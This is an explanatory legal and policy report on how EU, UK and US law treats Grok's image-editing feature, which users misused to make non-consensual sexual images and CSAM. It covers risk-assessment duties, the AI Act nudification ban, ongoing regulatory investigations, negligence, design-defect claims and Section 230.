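Even if nine in ten blocked users make their pictures elsewhere, a platform should still use the first filter as long as a sexual fake is more than about seven times as bad as a wrongly refused photo edit. The difference in harm is surely larger than that. xAI's own complaint against its user describes "real victims" and "profound and lasting harm", while a refused edit usually causes a minute of annoyance, though it can matter much more to a journalist or artist.

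The third filter is a harder case. At a weight of 100, Hand's formula would not require it, so the platform would let 71 more harmful requests succeed each day to spare 18,632 people a refusal. The formula permits this because it adds up small burdens, which together can outweigh a grave one. That is easier to accept when the same people bear the risks and enjoy the benefits. Here the victims gain nothing from the feature, while each refused user would lose little.

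An alternative is to compare the most that any one person could lose on each side. This protects victims better, but applied strictly, it would require adding filters until the tool refused almost everything, because every filter misses something. A more practical approach is to give extra weight to harm that falls on outsiders and look for precautions that burden legitimate users less. For example, results can be kept private until the user chooses to post them, which doesn't require refusing any harmless requests.

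The formula also requires numbers that nobody knows well. Humiliation has no market price, unlike a lost barge and its cargo. The platform itself estimates the probability of misuse before launch, and it has a financial reason to estimate low. If it counts only its own likely losses, such as fines and cancelled subscriptions, it will spend too little on protection even if it calculates correctly.

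### What the public thinks

Surveys give some guidance on how much weight to give each consideration. According to Fontana and colleagues, a US survey by Brigham and colleagues (2024), *Violation of My Body*, found strong opposition to making and sharing AI-generated intimate images without consent, especially images of sexual acts. Attitudes varied with gender, the creator's relationship to the person shown and views on sexual consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe similar condemnation across several societies, although some people were more lenient about viewing such images.

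The public also supports limits that are much harder to defend. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, by the head of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, describes a survey of 33 countries. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, and no more than 38 percent approved of political deepfakes. Most democracies protect much of this speech, so majority support alone does not make a safeguard reasonable.

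People are also wary of the government enforcing AI rules. In a May 2025 FIRE poll, 69 percent of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use such rules to silence criticism of elected officials. A duty limited to specific harms to identifiable people would fit these attitudes better than a general duty to prevent harmful content.

### Other yardsticks

Courts and regulators can also judge a company by what its competitors do, and X's launch looks poor by this standard. DiResta and Szóka recall that when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, Google switched off image generation until it had fixed the problem. Grok, by contrast, was openly advertised as a chatbot that would do things others won't, including making sexualised images, according to Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026).

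Industry practice is easy to observe and shows what is technically possible, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. Several companies that reported to Thorn lacked basic checks, so matching the average would be a low standard for an image generator.

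A second yardstick, which EU and UK law also use, is proportion to size and risk. A public tool that edits strangers' photos needs more testing than a private one that draws landscapes, even if both have the same number of users. This yardstick helps a company decide where to concentrate its effort but not when it has done enough, so it works best together with the Hand formula.

Most people reject any balancing for CSAM. An absolute ban is also easier to apply to CSAM than to sexual images of adults because, as DiResta and Szóka point out, the platform does not have to find out whether anyone consented. US law protects some imagery that involves no real child, but a platform can still ban it, as X does.

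Enforcement may be imperfect even when content is banned absolutely, so someone still has to decide how many checks are enough. Under such a ban, a platform may never treat the production of CSAM as an acceptable tradeoff for a popular feature. If it cannot make the risk very low, it should remove the function that creates it, for instance by refusing to edit photos of children.

### Which safeguards remain in dispute

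Most of the disagreement is about a few safeguards and about whether the law should require them.

| Safeguard | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Banning CSAM and checking uploads for known images | Widely accepted | The material is illegal almost everywhere, and matching rarely affects lawful speech |
| Suspending and prosecuting users who make illegal content | Widely accepted | Both sides hold these users responsible |
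| A working complaint process and an off switch | Widely accepted | They hardly affect legitimate users |
| Refusing to sexualise real people without permission | Widely accepted as company policy, disputed as a legal duty | Critics fear government power over speech, and satire needs an exception |
| Risk assessment and testing before launch | Widely accepted as good practice, disputed as a legal duty | Small companies may struggle with the cost |
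| Identity checks for all users | Disputed | They threaten anonymity and privacy |
| Blocking all adult sexual content or all depictions of politicians | Disputed | Filters would block art, education and satire |
| Liability for every harmful image that gets through | Disputed | Companies would block too much to protect themselves |

X's own rules already prohibited the NSII that Grok produced, so the disagreement about NSII is narrower than it appears from the argument about censorship. A duty to test before launch would have required X to check whether its new button complied with those rules.

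## What do EU and UK rules require before launch?

When X launched Grok's editing button, it was already legally required to assess the risks of new features under the DSA in the EU and the Online Safety Act 2023 (OSA) in the UK. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the OSA. Neither law requires a platform to get permission before launching. The platform decides whether a feature needs an assessment, writes one if it does, and launches. A regulator may examine the assessment later. The EU has since banned some image generators, and data protection law applies to any tool that edits photos of real people.

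### The DSA's yearly assessment and the extra one

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, including X. Under Article 34, they must identify and assess the systemic risks from the design of their service and its "related systems", or from how people use it. The listed risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections and children. Companies must consider how severe and how probable each risk is.

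The company must assess these risks at least once a year and before it deploys any function likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Without the pre-launch assessment, a feature launched just after an annual assessment could go unexamined for almost a year.

The DSA does not define a critical impact. X could argue that Grok already edited photos on request, so the button only made this quicker. That argument seems weak, because the button put editing next to other people's pictures, and journalists had reported seven months earlier that users were using Grok to undress women in photos. But the platform is the first to judge whether a feature has a critical impact, and it does so in private.

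Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It lists examples, such as redesigning a feature or testing its algorithms, but leaves the choice largely to the platform. It does not require a filter to catch everything. An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the platform must publish the assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the auditor's report, though it may leave out confidential material.

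Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age. A bad audit gives regulators useful evidence, but it evidently doesn't force a company to change quickly.

### Grok under the DSA

The European Commission opened a case about Grok on 26 January 2026. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X carefully assessed and reduced the risks under Articles 34 and 35. X also has to submit a separate risk assessment of Grok's functions, which it should have written before deploying them if they were likely to have a critical impact. A document written in 2026 can't show that X considered the risks in December 2025.

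On the same day, the Commission extended an older case about X's recommendation system to cover Grok's role in that system. The Commission can impose measures during the investigation if X makes no significant changes, or accept commitments from X if it does. The Grok case was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

X left Grok out of its three earlier risk reports. Whether this broke the law depends partly on whether Grok belongs to X's service. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that X offers Grok in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have included it. This is easiest to accept for the Grok account that posts in X's public threads and less obvious for Grok's separate app. Vergnolle wants the Commission to clearly define what counts as a related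 system, so that platforms cannot choose to leave out integrated services.

The earlier reports also barely covered how someone might abuse a picture of a child. According to Vergnolle, their treatment of the protection of minors focused mostly on age checks and controls on minors' access to X. One report described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. That rating might have been defensible for uploads, which X could match against lists of known material, but it could not have covered new pictures from Grok, which the report left out.

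X's 2026 report covers synthetic intimate imagery but focuses on pictures made elsewhere, which is odd because X is under investigation for pictures its own tool made. Other companies' reports have started to include risks from their own AI products. Google, for example, added the risk that people use AI to think about suicide and self-harm.

### What the Commission counts as an inadequate assessment

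The Commission has not published its view of X's assessments, but a case against Meta gives some idea of its standard. On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises both Meta's analysis and the measures that followed.

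Meta had identified scam advertisements as a risk, but the Commission says it did not properly assess how severe and probable the risk was, or look closely enough at scammers' recurring tactics. One tactic was to use AI-generated or manipulated content in which a public figure appeared to have profited from an investment. The risk stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual reports, which the Commission takes as a sign that the company failed to learn from experience. The Commission also found that Meta lacked adequate measures against fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk, and adequate tools for users to report them.

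By this standard, X's assessment would have to cover the specific ways people abused Grok, such as replying to a woman's photo and asking Grok to change her clothes, and estimate from X's own records how often this happens. A general statement that AI features can produce intimate imagery would not be enough. The assessment would also have to explain why X's measures had not stopped the few users who repeatedly abused Grok.

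The comparison is limited because Meta can still reply to the findings, and the Commission may change its conclusions. The Meta case also concerns a risk that lasted for years, whereas Grok's button was new. But people had abused Grok before the button launched, and the Commission expects companies to use the best available evidence on how people misuse their services.

The Commission opened the Meta case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. At the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings about Grok in the second half of 2028.

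### The EU's ban on nudification systems

While the Grok case continued, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibited practices to the list in Article 5 of the AI Act. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

One item concerns adults as well as children. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular generation or manipulation. The other item covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, as defined in a 2011 EU directive.

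Almost any capable image editor could produce such material if someone removed its safeguards, so the regulation limits when a provider breaks the ban. A provider breaks it by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the material. A provider also breaks it by offering a general system if all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
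- Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The ban therefore covers general tools such as Grok. The EU's explanatory recitals list possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters on requests and results, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a complaint process. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Providers must also expect people to try to get around them.

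It is still unclear how much reduction is enough. The invented feature's 95 percent filter lets through 1,500 harmful requests a day, which is hard to call reliable prevention, although it might match what other companies use. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Companies must therefore comply before they have the final guidance.

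### What the ban leaves out

The ban covers much less than the public argument about Grok did. It applies to depictions of genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts and sexually explicit activity. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly nude people that show none of these. The ban would therefore not cover most pictures of a woman in a bikini, even if a stranger made them to humiliate her.

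The ban would therefore probably have missed a large share of the pictures in the January counts. It would also miss some of the later abuse, because fewer than half of the NSII requests confirmed by Fontana and colleagues were for more nudity, and not every resulting picture will have exposed an intimate part. The DSA is broader because a platform must assess gender-based violence and harm to fundamental rights whether or not the picture shows nudity.

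The ban mostly doesn't cover ordinary users either. It applies to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the forbidden material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A pupil who uses AI to turn a classmate's photo into a nude image may commit a crime under national law, but would not normally break the AI Act.

The regulation slightly reduces the legal risk of testing for CSAM. Its recitals say the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a "without right" defence, under which someone with a lawful reason to handle the material does not commit the offence. This removes an obstacle under the AI Act, but it does not help testers in countries without such a defence.

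### Penalties and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

The Commission enforces both the DSA and the AI Act for AI systems inside very large platforms. Under the recitals, the DSA's risk assessment, risk-reduction measures and audit are the "first point of entry" for examining such a system, although the Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. So an annual report that leaves out a generator also makes the AI Act harder to enforce. Officials enforcing one law also need the company's agreement to use information gathered under the other, which could slow them down.

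National authorities supervise many other AI systems. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

### Did the EU need a new rule?

Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a ban and asks whether it should instead enforce the rules it already has. This is persuasive for X, because the DSA already required X to assess and reduce the risk. The absence of a ban therefore does not explain why nobody acted before the launch. She argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA in a case involving CSAM, it will struggle even more with disinformation or addictive design.

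The argument is weaker for small apps made only to digitally undress people, because Article 34 does not apply to them. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and connected about one in six of the women with sexual deepfakes. That figure includes search records that may have had no picture behind them. They found manipulated pictures of eight members, all women, still online. Most of the harm occurred on small, often offshore sites, where the DSA's strongest duties do not apply. The ban gives authorities a rule to use against small toolmakers, though finding and fining an offshore company will remain difficult.

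Digital rights groups had a different objection. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International and several other organisations, accepts that the harm is severe but argues that lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong procedure. The AI Act already has a process for adding prohibited practices, including a yearly review, but this ban came in a package meant to simplify the law. EDRi also fears that vague ideas of intimacy will lead companies to block consensual adult material and sexual health information. Writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann welcomed the planned ban in *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), but they also wanted to protect legitimate uses.

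EDRi's most relevant concern for platforms is that a provider should not be liable just because someone can trick or adapt its general tool. The final wording largely addresses this, because a single successful attack is not a reproducible outcome and a provider with reasonable safeguards has a defence even when some prohibited pictures get past them. The fear of excessive blocking is harder to dismiss, because a provider can be fined up to 7 percent of turnover for breaking the ban but faces no penalty under the ban for refusing a harmless request.

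### The UK's duty to reassess before a change

The OSA applies to services where users can share content with each other, and to search services, whatever their size. Before such a service makes "any significant change" to its design or operation, section 9 requires a new assessment of how the change could expose users to illegal content or help people commit crimes. Section 11 has a similar rule for services that children are likely to use. A significant change is presumably a lower threshold than the DSA's critical impact on risk, so a feature that doesn't require an extra assessment under the DSA may still need one in the UK.

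The service must then take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM, and must remove such content swiftly once it knows about it. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that if users can share a built-in generator's pictures on the service, the law treats those pictures as user-generated content, even though software made them. The law firm says Ofcom expects companies to assess risks and test models before deployment, limit the manipulation of real people's images, and monitor the tool once it is live.

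A one-click button for editing other people's photos looks like a significant change. Section 9 concerns any aspect of a service's design, and moving a function from a typed request to a button under every picture changes the design, even if Grok already had the ability, as X could again reply.

### The gap for private chats

The UK's Online Safety Act focuses on sharing, so the same sexual picture can fall under different rules depending on where the chatbot makes it. Ofcom (2026) described this gap on 3 February.

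| Where the chatbot makes the picture | What the OSA required in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| In a public reply on X | X had to meet the main duties on illegal content |
| In a chatbot whose users can share results with each other | The provider had to meet the main duties for the shared content |
| In a one-to-one chat, with no sharing and no web search | The main duties did not apply; if the picture was pornographic, the provider had to check users' ages |

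Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, so it considered only whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks. Age checks do not protect the people shown in such images. If a user saved one and posted it on X, X's duties would apply from then on, but Ofcom would have had no power over the safeguard that could have prevented the image from being created.

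Since 6 February 2026, another law has made it an offence to create or request an intimate image of another adult without consent, including with AI. The law applies to users, but does not require the tool's maker to refuse their requests.

On 16 February 2026, the prime minister promised to close the gap. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* reports that the government planned to amend the Crime and Policing Bill so that all chatbot providers, including those behind ChatGPT and Grok, would have to comply with the OSA's duties on illegal content. The bill became law on 29 April, but it is unclear whether the chatbot duties are in force, because many provisions of UK law take effect only when ministers make further regulations. A company planning a one-to-one image tool for British users would be unwise to rely on the gap that Ofcom described in February.

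The government also promised a rule requiring removal within 48 hours, which Shultz and colleagues describe as newly enacted. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Both changes should help victims after an image exists, but neither replaces a check before launch.

### Ofcom's case against X

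Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. The investigation originally covered risk assessments and safety measures for illegal content, and the separate duties to protect children from harmful content such as pornography.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that unverified accounts could still reach some age-restricted pornography on X under specific conditions, and that X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. The problem was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the children's duties, without making any finding on them, to focus on illegal content. This probably helps the Grok case, since the remaining duties, including the duty to assess risk, concern NSII and CSAM.

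Ofcom has not yet found that X broke the law, and it was still collecting evidence in October. If the evidence supports one, its next formal step would be a provisional notice, and X could reply before Ofcom made a final decision. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026.

Some of the evidence may come from an Ofcom audit. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom planned to examine X and Grok in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it controlled. Ofcom has published no results. If its researchers recorded refusals as well as the pictures Grok generated, they could estimate how often Grok's safeguards worked during roughly the same weeks that Fontana and colleagues studied.

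Ofcom is now examining Meta's risk assessments as well as X's. On 6 October, it opened an investigation into whether Meta failed to meet its duties to assess the risks of illegal content and the risks to children (*Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026).

### Data protection

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, can investigate image editing that Ofcom could not, because a photo of a recognisable person is personal data and editing it counts as processing, even if nobody shares the result. On 3 February 2026, the ICO opened an investigation into X and xAI. It covers whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently in developing and deploying Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

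UK data protection law requires an organisation to build safeguards into a system from the design stage. Before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people, it must also write an impact assessment. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before it starts processing. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to a regulator's check before launch, but it depends on the company admitting that a high risk remains. Since 5 February 2026, services that children are likely to use have also had to design in a higher standard of protection for children's data.

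For a built-in image editor, the clear advantage of this approach is that the law protects the person in the photo, who may never have used the tool. The user cannot waive that person's rights by agreeing to the platform's terms. The disadvantage is that a privacy assessment can easily focus on how the company stores and secures photos and overlook what users will do with them.

Regulators elsewhere take a similar view. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* describes a joint statement on behalf of 61 authorities that singles out image and video generation built into social media. The statement reminds companies of their existing legal duties and creates no new ones.

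### The regimes side by side

The table compares what each regime requires and how much a company could lose.

| Regime | What triggers the duty | Who must act | Is the assessment public? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Each year, and before a function likely to have a critical impact on risk | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes, after the audit and without confidential parts | 6 percent of worldwide turnover |
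| AI Act ban | Offering a system made for the forbidden material, or one that foreseeably produces it without adequate safeguards | Providers of any size, and professional users who make the material on purpose | The ban does not require one | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the lower for small and medium-sized companies |
| OSA | Before any significant change to the service | Search services and services where users share content | Not in full; the Act asks the largest services for a summary | £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
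| UK data protection law | Before processing that is likely to create a high risk | Any organisation that decides how to use the data | No | £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A company with a worldwide turnover of 10 billion, in pounds or euros, could be fined up to 600 million under the DSA, 700 million under the AI Act, 1 billion under the OSA and 400 million under data protection law. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

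EU and UK rules set very different maximum fines for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million faces at most €70,000 for breaching the AI Act ban, while the fixed amounts in UK law are far larger than its turnover. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so the start-up would never pay £18 million, but the UK maximum leaves it much less certain how large a fine could be.

Only the DSA requires platforms to publish a full assessment, and they do not have to do so until after the audit. Researchers could see from X's reports that it had left out Grok, which would have been much harder in the UK. If platforms published a summary at launch, researchers could object while the feature was still new.

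### Has any of these rules stopped a launch?

None of these rules stopped Grok's editing button. The Commission, Ofcom and the ICO all opened their cases after the surge. X made its main changes in January without a formal decision from any of them, although pressure from regulators probably contributed.

EU rules have delayed or ended other launches. In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not seen an impact assessment. Google released Bard in the EU about a month later. In April 2024, the Commission opened a DSA case because TikTok had launched a programme in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. The programme rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended it within days, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

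The TikTok case shows better than the Grok case what Article 34 can do. The Commission acted because the assessment was missing, and it did not have to prove how much harm the programme had caused. The programme was not a generative feature and had already reached users in two countries. The Commission could have taken the same approach to Grok if it had known about the button before the launch or in the first days after it.

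When regulators act years after a launch, a duty to assess a feature beforehand protects the first victims only if companies expect a penalty. The maximum DSA fine is 6 percent of turnover. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion thinks it has a one in ten chance of paying half that maximum. Its expected fine is €30 million, so if launching a month early would earn it an extra €50 million, it has a financial reason to skip the assessment. If the chance of a fine were one in two, the expected fine would be €150 million and waiting would be cheaper. Raising the maximum to 7 percent would increase the expected fine much less than enforcing the existing duty more often.

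The nudification ban had applied for only three days by 5 December 2026, too short to show whether it keeps products off the market. Its effect will also be hard to measure, because companies seldom announce features they decided not to launch.

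## Who is liable in the United States when a user misuses the tool?

Unlike the EU and the UK, the United States has no federal law that requires platforms to assess a generative feature before launch. American platforms still have a reason to anticipate misuse, because victims may sue them. A woman who sues over a sexual deepfake usually has to show that the platform was careless or that its tool was defective. The platform may reply that Section 230, a 1996 law, protects it, or that the claim violates free speech.

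### Section 230 and pictures made on request

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a man makes a fake sexual image at home and posts it on a social network, the woman in it can sue him but usually not the network. Section 230 does not protect the network for content it provided itself. The law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, so the user and the platform can both be providers of the same picture.

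Lawyers can disagree about who is liable when a platform's own model makes the picture. The platform could argue that the user provided the photo and the idea, and that the model only carried out an instruction, much as a word processor does. *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that xAI took a similar position in three cases, denying responsibility by arguing that users, not xAI, had generated the pictures. A platform could also argue that the output comes from other people's training data. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner considers this argument hard to sustain when the model does not reproduce any particular work (*What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*).

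The victim's reading is that the platform is at least a co-creator. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed against xAI for three plaintiffs from Tennessee, argues that the resulting picture is the model's own creation. The user writes a prompt, but the model performs every step that turns visual noise into a picture. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 may not cover generated output, although remarks at a hearing are not legally binding.

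Many courts hold that a service helped to develop unlawful content if it contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website, which matched people looking for shared housing, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to sort listings. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 did not protect these questions, because the site had contributed to the alleged discrimination. The court held that Section 230 did protect an open comment box in which users could write what they liked.

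The table applies this test to four situations. The last column is a prediction because courts have hardly begun to apply the test to generated pictures.

| What the user does | Where the harmful part comes from | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads a finished sexual fake | The user | Strong |
| Writes a defamatory sentence and asks the tool to put it on a poster | Mostly the user | Fairly strong |
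| Supplies an ordinary photo and asks for a nude version | The user has the idea, and the model draws the body | Doubtful |
| Makes a harmless request and gets a nude picture of a real person | The model | Very weak |

Most NSII made with Grok belongs in the third row. The victim's reading seems stronger for these images because the model adds the part of the picture that makes it abusive. It seems stronger still if the company also advertised that the tool would make sexual content. The platform can argue that its tool is neutral, like the comment box, because it edits whatever users ask for, but the comment box added nothing to what people typed.

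Courts disagree about whether platforms can be held liable for what their algorithms recommend. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), another law firm's review, contrasts a federal appeals court that let claims over TikTok's recommendations proceed with a New York court that protected Meta's. Both cases involved algorithms that sorted other people's posts. Claims over a generator's output should be easier to win, because a generator makes new content.

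In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence early in a case. Masnick and Beadon explain on the technology blog Techdirt that the court treated Section 230 as a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will face long and costly lawsuits before they can get them dismissed. The ruling matters for xAI because victims have brought several of the main cases in California.

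### Was the platform negligent?

To win a negligence case, the woman must show that the platform owed her a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her harm. A court can use the Hand formula to decide what care was reasonable. Duty and causation both depend partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, so the reports from May 2025 that people were using Grok to undress women in photos would be important evidence.

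The platform will probably argue that the user's wrongdoing relieves it of liability. American courts sometimes accept this argument when someone commits an unexpected crime between the defendant's mistake and the injury. But the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, makes an exception if the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that very crime. This exception would cover a hotel that gives its room keys to anyone who asks.

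Gun makers have had more success with this argument. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers' marketing was too remotely connected to the shootings. Unlike a gun maker, which loses control of a gun when it sells it, xAI processes every request on its own systems and can refuse any of them. That control should make a duty easier to establish for a built-in feature than for a gun or a downloadable model.

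A victim will find it harder to prove that the lack of a filter caused her harm if the user was persistent. Suppose a reasonable filter would have blocked 95 percent of harmful requests. If the user would have tried only once, the filter would very probably have prevented the picture. If the user would have tried 14 versions of the request, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success, the filter would have stopped all 14 only about 49 percent of the time (0.95^14). Civil plaintiffs normally have to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, so this victim would narrowly fail to prove that the filter would have protected her. She would do better to argue that a careful platform would also have limited repeated attempts.

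### Was there a safer design?

A design defect claim concerns the product itself. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. California is more favourable to victims because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California has also allowed bystanders to sue since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), so the woman in the photo would not need to have used Grok to bring a claim.

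A safer design for Grok's editing button should not be hard to identify. X could have limited it to users' own photos, kept the results private or checked the output for sexualised images of real people. Federal evidence rules prevent a victim from using X's January block to prove that the December design was defective, because companies might otherwise avoid fixing dangerous products. But she could use the block to show that a safer design was feasible if xAI disputed that. Other companies' existing practices in December 2025 would be simpler evidence.

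Some courts have separated a product's design from the content people see on it. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned Snap's own design. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube on similar grounds. According to Boies Schiller Flexner, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed a minor regardless of the content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

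This distinction applies less clearly to sexual fakes, because the picture itself injures the victim. She may not need the distinction, though. If a court finds that the model created the picture, Section 230 doesn't protect the platform even when the claim is about content.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

The best-known ruling on harm from a generative product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense relationship with one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in central Florida, decided which of Garcia's claims could proceed.

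Conway let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She found it plausible that the company owed a duty of care because the risks of human-like chatbots were foreseeable. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were speech.

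A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Character.AI was defective or that it caused the death. It also did not decide the speech question or whether Section 230 covers generated content. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial. Garcia's son was a user of the product, whereas most victims of Grok were other people whom a user targeted, so her case does not show whether a user's crime relieves the company of responsibility.

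In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided the same month, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT. Quinn Emanuel explains that the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings to users and on OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce errors. Warnings, like labels, do little against NSII, but the court's reasoning about efforts to reduce errors should apply there too. This gives companies an incentive to test their safeguards and keep records of the results.

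### The private lawsuits over Grok

The Tennessee plaintiffs filed their complaint in San José on 16 March 2026. They allege that xAI's model turned real pictures of them as minors into CSAM, and that xAI licensed the model to other companies whose apps could do the same. The complaint has 13 counts, including negligence, defective design, public nuisance and violations of federal laws against child sexual exploitation. By July, according to the state of Minnesota, the case had five child plaintiffs.

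The complaint lists safeguards it calls industry standard, including filtered training data, red-teaming, checks on requests and results, and hash matching. Large rivals used most of these, but several of the companies that reported to Thorn lacked some, so xAI can dispute how standard they were. The plaintiffs also claim that a model able to sexualise adults "cannot be prevented" from making CSAM. The risk is real, but the claim is too strong because filters can stop much of this material.

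KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a separate class action in San José with four plaintiffs. A woman from South Carolina alleges that she posted a fully clothed photo on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version. A plaintiff from Ohio alleges at least six altered pictures in two days, and a man from New Jersey alleges two. The fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to use X, says that her father used Grok to sexualise childhood photos of her, and those pictures never appeared on X.

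xAI has so far fought this case over where and when a court should hear it. It asked the judge to move the case to Texas, because X's terms require users to sue there, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The company argued that the three X users had clicked a button on a notice about the terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not proved what each of them saw or agreed to. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He also let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms, because their fear of retaliation was reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*).

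These rulings do not settle liability, but the dispute over the terms matters beyond these cases. A platform can try to use its terms to choose the court or limit what its users can claim. It has a much weaker basis for doing this to people who never joined, and a generator can harm anyone whose photo a user can find.

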